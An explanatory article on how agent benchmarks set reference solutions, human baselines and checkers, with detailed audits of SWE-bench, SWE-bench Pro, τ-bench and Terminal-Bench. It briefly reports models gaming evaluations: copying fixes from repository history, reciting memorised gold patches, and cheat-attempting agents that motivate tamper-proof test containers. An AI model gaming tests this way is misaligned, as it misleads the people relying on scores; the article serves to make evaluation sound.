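# How reference solutions and human baselines are set for AI agent benchmarks

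## What reference solutions and human baselines do

An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well agents do work such as repairing a program, booking a flight or reconciling accounts. Older tests of language models mostly paired each question with a correct answer, and marking meant comparing the model's answer with it. Agents' work is harder to mark because they can reach a good result by many routes, and they leave behind edited files or altered databases instead of a multiple-choice answer.

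Makers of AI agent benchmarks rely on reference solutions and human baselines, both of which come from people. A reference solution is a worked answer or result that the makers treat as correct. A human baseline is the measured or estimated performance of people on the same tasks. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, explains that a baseline helps readers tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. A reference solution or a human baseline can appear as a line marked "human" on a chart of model scores, but the two lines would mean quite different things.

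### The parts of a task

Suppose a company's mail server has stopped delivering messages. The agent receives a short instruction to restore delivery within an hour without losing any queued messages. It also receives an environment, here a sealed copy of the server with its logs and settings. When the agent stops, a checker decides whether the attempt succeeded. The checker can be a set of tests, another AI model or a person. For the mail server, a small program that sends a test message and counts the queue would be enough. The benchmark's score is the share of tasks the agent passes, or its average mark if tasks allow partial success.

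*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines most of its tasks by their instructions, starter resources such as code and data, and a scoring function. An agent's final report does not establish whether it completed the task. In an example from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Evaluators also run each task several times because a model that passes once may fail on the next run. The model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs its steps, so every score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

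### Four uses of a reference solution

For the mail server, the reference solution might be a five-command script that finds a wrong address in a settings file, corrects it and restarts the service. Many benchmark makers call such a script an oracle. One reason they run it is to show that the task is possible. *SkillsBench* (2026), which measures how much packaged know-how helps agents, includes a task only if its reference solution passes the checker. *ContractBench* (2026) has 33 tasks, each in ten randomised variants, and its reference solutions passed all 330 runs.

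Such runs show only that a task is solvable in a narrow sense. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), an essay on building tasks for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, counts a task as solvable if someone who knows exactly what to do could finish it within the limits on time and resources. Most people attempting a task don't have that knowledge, so a successful run doesn't show that they could finish it within those limits.

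The same run tests the checker. If the reference solution fails, either the solution or the checker is wrong, and the makers can find the error before they attribute a failure to a model. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes an automatic solver in its Agentic Benchmark Checklist for this reason. But a checker that passes every attempt would also pass the reference solution. The procedure in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) therefore also tests that the checker fails an attempt that accomplishes nothing, fails one that states the required outputs without writing them, and passes a correct output in an accepted alternative spelling.

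In some benchmarks, the reference solution supplies the answer that the agent must match. The checker compares the agent's number with the reference number, or the final state of a database with the state that the reference actions produce. Errors or needless precision in the reference then lead to wrong marks. Anthropic's guide describes a checker that penalised 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. Authors can also tie a test to one solution unintentionally. Bercovich warns of tests "built backwards from one answer", which reject other correct approaches that the instruction allows.

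The remaining use is to mark a point on a scale, so that a result can count as better or worse than the reference instead of only right or wrong. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data, matters here because a model may repeat a solution that it should have had to work out. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can invent better machine-learning methods, addresses this by using the strongest established method that could be reproduced as the baseline to beat in each task. A model that only recalls a known method will therefore probably not beat the baseline.

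### The normalised score

Raw results do not compare well across tasks. A saving of 20 seconds may be trivial on one program and remarkable on another. Benchmark makers get round this by fixing two points: a weak starting point, such as random guessing or the unimproved program that the agent receives, counts as 0, and the reference result counts as 1. If y is the agent's raw result, its normalised score s is

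$$s = \frac{y - y_{\text{start}}}{y_{\text{reference}} - y_{\text{start}}}$$

In an invented example, an agent has to improve an image classifier. The starting program labels 50% of the images correctly, and the reference solution labels 80%. A model's program reaches 74%, so its score is (74 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 24/30 = 0.8. If the benchmark's makers later adopt a new reference solution that reaches 90%, the same program's score falls to (74 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 24/40 = 0.6. If they had instead started with a weak reference of 70%, the program would have scored 24/20 = 1.2, and someone could have reported that the model beat the expert.

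The formula also works when lower scores are better, since both differences change sign. If an agent cuts a program's running time from 60 seconds to 30, and the reference solution takes 20, the result is (30 − 60) / (20 − 60) = 0.75.

Other choices move the number as well:

| Rule for scoring the same 74% result | Score |
|---|---|
| Start 50%, reference 80% counts as 1 | 0.80 |
| Start 50%, reference 90% counts as 1 | 0.60 |
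| Start 40%, reference 80% counts as 1 | 0.85 |
| Start 50%, reference 80% counts as 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Plain ratio to the 80% reference, no starting point | 0.93 |

Current benchmarks differ on each of these choices. The top of the scale in *Apodex Discovery* (2026) is the best result known to be attainable. AIRS-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, uses the best public result as of the benchmark's publication, according to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026). Freezing the reference keeps later scores comparable, but the reference becomes outdated. AIRS-Bench sets its zero point at the worst score among all the agents observed, so adding one very bad agent would raise the scores of the others that fall short of the reference. MLS-Bench puts its best baseline at 0.5, which a reader used to other benchmarks might mistake for completing half the task.

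Scoring conventions differ for agents that outperform the reference. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps its robotics scores at the expert's level, which hides any improvement on the expert. *OR-License* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems, allows ratios above 1, which mean that the agent's solution is better than the expert's. Neither convention is wrong, but a score of "1.0 against the expert" is hard to interpret without knowing which one applies.

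### Four kinds of human performance

A baseliner is a person who attempts a task so that the result can serve as a human baseline. Researchers measure these attempts in different ways, so "human performance" can mean how often people succeed, the best result any of them achieves, how long they take, or what their work costs.

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports on success rate, best performance, time and cost from one small study, in which the company Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified accounting tasks. Their average score, the closest figure in the study to a success rate, was about 37%. The best accuracy was about 90%, most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours, and AI did the work for about a tenth of the cost. The model Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes on each, so the choice of human figure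 hardly matters here. It would matter for a model that scored 60%, which would beat the average accountant but not the best one.

Time is the easiest of the four to misread, because researchers often count only the people who finished. On HCAST, a set of software tasks, baseliners worked towards a target score. Kwa and colleagues estimated task lengths from 286 of roughly 460 attempts, excluding failures and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. A "two-hour task" in this sense takes two hours for people who complete it, regardless of how many fail. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, baseliners instead had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. METR's time horizon, a measure that Kwa and colleagues introduced, builds on such data. It is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that a model will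 succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

Some human baselines contain no timed human attempt. Where reliable completion times are missing, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality-assurance run. In the 2025 study, 148 of 169 tasks had measured baselines and 21 had estimates. Measured times are less common for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and only five of them have measured human times.

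Estimates of how long a task takes people are only somewhat less accurate than measurements. An analysis by METR (2026) suggests that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Timing several people reduces the error. The figure for estimates comes only from tasks that someone later completed under timed conditions, so estimates may be less accurate for tasks that nobody could complete. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) labels its benchmarks by whether people attempted every task, the human data are approximate or sampled, or there are only estimates. Such labelling is not standard. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines and judges existing methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented.

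### Solvable tasks, human success and the ceiling

A reference solution is not a human baseline, even when a human wrote it. Its author often knows the answer beforehand, and may have planted the fault that the script repairs. Bercovich describes solutions that skip diagnosing the problem because the author is "just writing down the answer to a known one". The author also works without time pressure. Some of the best Terminal-Bench tasks took the author and reviewer months of exchanges and well over forty hours of work.

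Prior knowledge of a codebase can greatly reduce the time a person needs to fix it. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real faults from METR's own code. A maintainer fixed one of them in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81, and both fixes earned full marks. In the same study, a person completed every task at least once to confirm that it was possible, but the human baseline excludes many of these attempts because they were made by in-house staff or under different conditions.

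On the mail server task, the reference script passes the checker every time, so the task is 100% solvable. Ten administrators who have never seen the server then get an hour each. Seven restore delivery, two are still reading logs when the hour ends, and one loses the waiting messages by emptying the queue to free space. The human success rate is 70%. The 100% means that it is possible to get from the instruction to a passing result, and the 70% is the share of people who did so in time. If a report counted a task as "solved by humans" when at least one person succeeded, the same ten attempts would give a human figure of 100%.

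The ceiling is the highest score that honest, correct work can reach given the benchmark's errors. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, each with a reference solution that passes, but in six of them the checker looks for a file in a place that the instruction never mentions. An audit of Terminal-Bench found this kind of fault, according to Anthropic's guide. The reference solutions pass because the people who wrote them knew where the file had to go. Anyone else can do everything right and still fail, so the ceiling is 94%, lucky guesses aside, even though every task has a working solution. A model that scores 90% has failed ten tasks, six of them because of the benchmark's errors.

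Errors can lower a score by far more than six points. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published research, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found the overprecise marking, along with ambiguous instructions and tasks whose random elements made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, and with a less constrained scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because the scaffold also changed, the 53-point rise can't be attributed to the errors alone. Human baseliners would also have lost points on the faulty tasks and checker, so comparing the model's 42% with a human score from a repaired version would have made the model look much weaker than it was.

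## SWE-bench: merged code changes as reference solutions

The easiest reference solutions to obtain are those that people have already written for another reason, and open-source projects contain many of them. Open-source developers work in public, mostly on the website GitHub, where each project keeps its code in a repository that records past versions. Someone who finds a fault or wants a new feature writes an issue. A developer responds with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge the change if they accept it. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in 2023, builds tasks from these records and uses the merged change as the reference solution.

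### From a resolved issue to a task

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are small programs that run parts of the code and check the results. Another round of filtering left 2,294 tasks.

SWE-bench separates each pull request's test changes from its other changes. The other changes form the "gold patch", a list of lines to add and remove, which is the reference solution. SWE-bench then adds the new tests to the repository as it stood before the fix and runs them with and without the gold patch. It keeps a candidate task only if at least one test fails without the patch and passes with it. These fail-to-pass tests check whether the issue is fixed. Tests that pass both times are regression tests, which check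 whether existing features still work, and the median task has 51 of them.

The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it was before the fix, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, excluding tests. It sees neither the gold patch nor the tests. It must write a patch that makes every fail-to-pass and regression test pass. The average gold patch changes about 33 lines in one or two files, so a good part of the work is finding where to make the change.

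The checker never compares the agent's patch with the gold patch, and Jimenez and colleagues count it as a strength that a model can solve an issue differently from the developers. But the gold patch still affects grading, because the tests come from the same pull request. Their author wrote them to check that fix, sometimes after a discussion the agent can't read. Most of the benchmark's later problems stem from this, since a test written for one fix can reject an equally good alternative or accept a bad one its author didn't anticipate.

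The best model in the original SWE-bench paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. SWE-bench has no human baseline to compare this score with.

### SWE-bench Verified and its time estimates

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could do software work on their own, and came to suspect that many tasks were unfair. One of these tasks comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library in which, according to an issue, a function ignores a setting called "copy". The test requires the function to warn that the setting is obsolete, in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the pull request, so an agent that made the setting work would fail.

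For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers with Python experience reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. They first had to pass a test built on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for vague issue text and for tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including other faults, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, which left roughly 540. It kept 500 of these, including as many as possible of those estimated to take over an hour, and released them with the SWE-bench team as SWE-bench Verified.

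GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 16% on the original tasks and 33.2% on the new set. Some of the increase may have come from easier tasks, since the new set has a smaller share of long ones. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

The difficulty labels record reviewers' guesses at how long a developer would need to decide on a solution and write it. No developers were timed, so the labels are not a measured human baseline, although they are easily mistaken for one. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks take less than 15 minutes, 259 take between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 take more than an hour. They assumed that the task was sound and that the developer could work it out, so the estimates, like METR's task lengths, describe only people who succeed. OpenAI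 expected a typical engineer to solve fewer than 100% of the tasks. The reviewers had also had time to get to know each codebase, and METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers suggests that familiarity can change the time a great deal.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. This slowdown could have meant that the remaining tasks were too hard for the models or were broken. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers flagged.

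They judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or person to solve. In 49 of them (35.5% of the 138), the tests required details of the gold patch that a correct solution doesn't need. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests checked for behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. The other seven had assorted faults.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how tests can be too strict. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this wrote a new helper function, `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. If an agent gives the function a different name, or writes the same logic without a separate function, the tests fail with an import error before checking any diagrams. The name isn't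 in the issue, and an agent has no reason to guess it.

In one task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the tests cover more than the task description. The function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The description contains only an issue reporting that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The original pull request fixed this issue and two others about the same function, and it extended the function to divisors that aren't prime. The tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the rest.

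If all 82 tasks are impossible and the other 418 are sound, the audit implies a ceiling for the whole benchmark:

$$\frac{82}{500} = 16.4\%, \qquad 100\% - 16.4\% = 83.6\%$$

The best score at the time was less than three points below this 83.6% ceiling. Neither assumption behind the ceiling is quite safe. A careful agent might pass a few of the 82 tasks by following a project's naming habits, which would raise the ceiling slightly. But OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. If o3 solved some of those because it had seen the fixes before, some of their tests may also be too strict, and the ceiling for an agent that hadn't seen the fixes would be lower than 83.6%.

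The 2024 review missed 82 bad tasks, even though any one of three reviewers could reject a task. The sympy tests probably look reasonable to a reviewer who doesn't notice that the pull request closed three issues. In 2026, OpenAI could use a strong model's repeated failures to decide where to look, which the 2024 reviewers couldn't do.

### How a model can exceed the ceiling

The ceiling applies only to models that have not seen the gold patch during training. A model that has seen it can pass the flawed pylint task because it has memorized the function name `get_annotation`. Such contamination is hard to avoid because projects publish their fixes and model developers train on public code.

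OpenAI first noticed training-data contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning includes a note that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce it in version 4.1.

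Thirty-one tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark. If all of them were among the 82 flawed tasks, a model that solved them and every sound task would score 449 out of 500, or 89.8%, well above the ceiling. A model that scored 80% with the help of these 31 would have passed only 369 of the 418 sound tasks. An equally good model that remembered none of the fixes would score 73.8%, and people reading the leaderboard would attribute the difference to skill.

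To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, from only the task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and GPT-5.2 recalled a gold patch from a fragment of the issue. GPT-5 could see the gold patches while it asked, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed them. The published transcripts are the strongest cases, and a model that can recite a fix under questioning may not use it during a normal run. The Django example is better evidence of use in a normal run, because the model was doing the task when it showed what it remembered.

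In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared models' performance on pull requests from before and after the start of that year. They found little difference for most models, which they took as a sign that models weren't reproducing later versions of the code. But the models in that comparison solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, so there were few successes that memorization could have explained.

An agent may not need to remember the fix, because the issue text sometimes contains it. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes an earlier manual analysis of 251 patches by one GPT-4 agent, in which the issue text contained the complete solution in 32.67% of cases. The repository can also reveal the fix if its history runs past the date of the fix. When the research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it deletes all history after the issue's date and cuts off network access, as described in its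 *SWE-bench Verified*.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) had designed it with both problems in mind. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held back to check for overfitting, and 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups. The public tasks come from projects under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to deter companies from training commercial models on the code.

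The gold patches are again merged changes, but larger, averaging 107 lines across four files. Human writers filled in missing context in the issue and added a list of requirements. Where the tests call a function or class by name, the task description gives the name, so the agent in the pylint example would have known what to call its function. Reviewers also removed tests irrelevant to the description or too broad.

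The best score on the public tasks rose from 43.6% in Deng and colleagues' September 2025 tests to 80.3% by the time of OpenAI's second audit. Some of this progress came from models copying the correct solution from a project's history. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 after finding such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. After the firm replaced it with a different benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

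In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* presented the audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the repository and ran tests, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, five months after making it.

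Some of the earlier faults remain despite the added requirements. The Decoder gives an example from the Open Library project in which the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the description fails.

It is tempting to subtract 30% from 100% and call the result a ceiling of 70%. That would be wrong, because "broken" here also covers tests that are too lenient. If a test checks only half of a feature, a complete and correct patch still passes it. The fault lets bad work through, and it takes nothing away from the score that good work can reach. OpenAI reports how often lenient tests were the main fault, so one can make a rough correction:

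| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Lenient tests as the main fault | about 30 (4.1% of 731) | about 69 (9.4% of 731) |
| Other broken tasks | about 170 | about 180 |
| Ceiling if all of these are impossible | about 77% | about 75% |

These figures are approximate. Engineers often found several faults in one task, so a task with lenient tests may also have a misleading description that causes honest attempts to fail. No one closely reviewed the 445 tasks that passed the filter. The best score, 80.3%, is above both estimates, which suggests that some tasks labelled as broken can still be passed by guessing well or knowing the fix.

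*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the benchmark's requirement lists for often including details of the gold patch that the tests never check. Deng and colleagues maintain that the lists describe expected behaviour without prescribing how to implement it. They acknowledge that their results measure whether a model can carry out a detailed specification, not whether it can resolve an ambiguous one. A programmer working from a user's bug report usually has to do both.

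### Wrong patches that pass

Lenient tests can change which agent ranks first, even though they don't lower the highest achievable score. Zhu and colleagues, whose checklist the previous section introduced, state that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions on SWE-bench Verified are wrong because its tests miss important cases. Their figure comes from *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), where the details are slightly different.

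Yu, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write additional tests and ran them on patches that had already passed. Two of the researchers examined each case where a patch behaved differently from the gold patch. One task, from the plotting library seaborn, requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in its two inputs. The original test covers only data with gaps in both inputs, so a patch that crashed when only one input had gaps still passed. The researchers found that 26 of the 500 tasks had inadequate tests, and that 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tests were wrong.

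They also found a bug in the program that reads test results from log files, and fixing it exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches. With both corrections, 11 of the 45 agents they could rescore on the December 2024 leaderboard (24.4%) changed rank. Lenient tests account for only part of these rank changes. The scores changed little, but a few wrongly accepted patches are enough to reorder agents that are less than a point apart. The leading agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left them tied.

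*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used more aggressive tests and found a much larger effect. It used language models to write deliberately faulty patches that pass the existing tests, and then to write new tests that catch them. The new tests rejected almost one in five of the top 30 agents' passing patches on SWE-bench Verified (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% (from 394 solved tasks to 311), and it dropped from first place to fifth.

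How many of those rejected patches are wrong depends on how one reads the issue. The study's example is a Django issue requesting a different way to pass a database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text before passing it. The original test uses only text passwords, and 25 patches without the conversion pass it. The new test uses a password that isn't text, and all 25 fail. Yu, Cao and colleagues consider the conversion part of the requirement because the other program accepts only text. Yet their summary of the issue doesn't mention it, and an engineer in OpenAI's audit might well have called the new test a check for unstated behaviour. The method includes a step that loosens tests tied too closely to the gold patch, but language models decide what counts as too close. The 62.2% is probably best read as a sign that the original score was inflated by an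 unknown amount.

SWE-bench is also lenient because it runs only the test files that the pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that leaving out a project's other tests noticeably inflates scores. It recommends running all of the developers' tests by default, except those for things like code style. Some incorrect patches still pass all of these tests.

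### Cheap to find, expensive to check

Merged code changes make realistic reference solutions and take little human work to collect. Users ran into the faults in codebases larger than any benchmark author would write from scratch, and the project's maintainers thought each fix was good enough to merge. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that collected 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories in 20 programming languages, with no manual verification.

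Merged code changes need a lot of checking after they are collected. The 2024 review took about 5,100 ratings to select 500 tasks, and 82 of those tasks later turned out to be bad. The two audits in 2026 needed at least 2,250 more task reviews by engineers. Turning code changes into benchmark tasks also loses some of the realism. As OpenAI points out, issues and pull requests come out of long exchanges between people, and a contributor who is unsure what a maintainer wants can ask. The agent gets only the first message and has to pass tests that reflect how the conversation ended.

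The benchmarks' makers have said little in reply. The SWE-bench website still describes SWE-bench Verified as a subset "for reliable evaluation", although the team has since released other benchmarks, including ProgramBench, in which models write software from scratch. Scale AI removed some faulty tests from *SWE-Bench Pro* in February 2026, including tests that only worked in 2025, according to the news page of the benchmark's code repository. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark came later, and Scale AI appears not to have responded to it publicly.

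OpenAI released all of its annotations in 2024, but neither 2026 audit came with labels showing which tasks its reviewers had rejected, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Without those labels, repairs are harder, and outsiders can't recalculate scores on the sound tasks or check the judgements of a company whose own models compete on these benchmarks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail with task labels, and a second score for the cleaner part of the benchmark. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to report SWE-bench Pro scores, with footnotes about signs of memorisation.

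One alternative is to keep the real repositories but replace the inherited tests. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses criteria that open-source maintainers write for judging whether a patch is fit to merge. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other patches get a weighted score. The best model listed, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5% in October 2026. Criteria written by maintainers can allow for more than one good design, which tests from an old pull request were not written to do. But someone has to write the criteria for every task, and avoiding that work was much of the reason for using merged fixes.

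## τ-bench and Terminal-Bench: reference solutions written by task authors

Benchmark makers who invent their own tasks also have to write the reference solutions. This takes more work than collecting merged fixes, but it lets the same people write the instruction, the solution and the checker, and make them match. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, and Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on a command line, both work this way. A mistake in a reference solution matters more in τ-bench, where the solution supplies the answer key, than in Terminal-Bench, where it only has to pass the task's own tests.

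### A database state and a script

The software company Sierra released τ-bench in June 2024. A language model plays a customer, following a private note about what the customer wants. The agent talks to this simulated customer, follows a written company policy, and uses tools to look up or change database records. In one airline task, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles, and wants the agent to cancel and rebook if it can't change the ticket. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The customer's basic economy ticket was booked 21 hours ago, so the agent should cancel it and book a new one.

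The reference solution is the list of tool calls that the task's author considers correct. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* describes how the checker resets the database, runs those calls, and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. The checker also searches the agent's replies for any required text, such as a number the customer asked for. An attempt passes only if the databases match and the required text appears. The agent can look things up in any order and word its replies as it likes.

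*SABER* (2025) compared the actions in three models' τ-bench logs with the reference solutions. Each additional deviation in the number of state-changing actions, such as cancelling a booking, cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on retail tasks. The scoring rule nearly guarantees this result, because an extra booking leaves the database different from the reference. Under this rule, a model's score also depends heavily on whether the task author picked the right state-changing actions.

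For a Terminal-Bench task, the author supplies an instruction, a packaged computing environment, tests, limits on time and memory, and a solution script, `solve.sh`. Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark, includes an "oracle" agent that copies the script into the environment and runs it. The tests then check the result as they would for a model. They don't compare the model's work with the script's, so the author can rewrite the script without changing any model's score, whereas changing the reference actions in τ-bench can turn a pass into a failure.

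### Current versions and their reviews

Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists five versions of Terminal-Bench, from 80 tasks in May 2025 to 66 in version 4.0, released in August 2026. Most of the current tasks date from version 3.0, which came out a month earlier. The Terminal-Bench call for contributions was for tasks based on work that someone would be paid to do, with the goal that the best models would solve at most 30% of them. Agents fail broken tasks as well as hard ones, so reviewers need to tell the two apart.

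According to the Terminal-Bench 3.0 announcement, each task passed through automated checks, language-model judges and human reviewers, including experts in the task's field. The team also ran the reference script, strong agents that made an honest attempt, and an agent that tried to cheat. The tests run in a separate container, which makes it harder for an agent to tamper with them and lets the team regrade saved work when a test changes.

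Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks and repaired 19. Of the eight, two had become too easy, two made models refuse, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved problems. The announcement also sets out rules for version numbers. A change to an instruction or environment requires rerunning the agents, and a change to a test requires regrading their saved work. Old results remain valid after a repair to an unreliable reference script.

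The maintained version of τ-bench is τ³-bench, which Sierra released in March 2026. Harbor Hub's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in four domains: airline, retail, telecom and banking. According to EvalScope, another evaluation tool, more than 75 tasks were repaired. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement credits many of the repairs to outsiders, especially an Amazon audit called τ²-Bench Verified, and says the repairs include corrections to wrong expected actions.

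Some of the telecom tasks are checked automatically when a program generates them. *Tau3 Bench*, a third-party walk-through of the code, describes how the program starts a fresh environment, introduces the fault, replays the expected repair, and confirms that everything works again.

### What a passing reference run proves

ContractBench shows both the value and the limits of this kind of check. Its tasks involve things like a download link that expires after a set time and stops working if a single character changes. Each task has ten variants, which differ in their tokens, ordering and timing. The 33 reference programs passed all 330 runs. *ContractBench* concludes that every task is "provably solvable" and that the checker accepts the intended behaviour, and both conclusions are sound.

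But the 330 runs cover only 33 solutions. They don't show whether the checker would accept calls made in a different order that also respects every deadline, or whether it would reject a wrong attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 77 of its 99 attempts. The checker could have rejected good work among the 22 failures or accepted bad work among the 77 passes. ContractBench's checker is designed to read a full log of the agent's requests, which makes both errors less likely, but the 330 runs aren't evidence of that.

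Other faults need other trial runs:

| Trial run | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | The task is impossible, or the checker rejects the author's own answer |
| Reference solution again, months later | Something outside the task has changed |
| A correct solution by another route | The checker is too strict |
| An agent that does nothing | The checker passes untouched work |
| Known wrong answers, or an agent told to cheat | The checker is too lenient |

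Reference runs can miss faults in tasks, as happened with Terminal-Bench 2.0. Before the benchmark's release in November 2025, its tasks went through human review, checks by language models and tests for ways to cheat. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe an audit that found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, which they repaired for version 2.1.

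The instruction and the tests disagreed in 16 of the 28 tasks. In a task about speeding up a database query, the tests required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instruction didn't mention this. The Terminal-Bench (2026) release notes describe a different fault in the same task: the instruction asked for one dialect of the query language and the tests required another. An author's script can satisfy an unstated requirement without the author noticing it.

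Another 12 tasks had broken because of changes to software packages, websites or other things outside the benchmark. Merrill and Shaw (2025) had already seen this in the first version with a task to download a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution could work one day and fail the next. Rerunning the reference script is a good way to find these tasks, and Buchanan and colleagues relied on it because cheaper AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks were affected. Rerunning the script can still miss a change that breaks only another way of solving the task.

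Eight tasks had overly tight limits on time, memory or other resources, which their authors had set from their own usage. The repaired tasks allow at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests need, which still leaves little room for an agent that has to work out what's wrong. On version 2.1, more than half of the failed attempts ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one scaffold than with another, and most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as much time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours for every task.

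The repairs changed scores more than rankings. Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code gained about 12 points and rose three places, but the order of the 19 agents barely changed (rank correlation 0.958). Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mostly because the new tests accepted solutions that the old ones had rejected. Some repairs made tests stricter, and the two weakest agents lost points.

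AI agents did much of the searching in this audit, and people decided what to repair. The AI auditors found 20 of the 28 tasks on the final repair list (71.4%). They flagged 35 tasks in total, so 57.1% of their flags were correct. These figures may overstate the auditors' accuracy, because their findings helped to make the list.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

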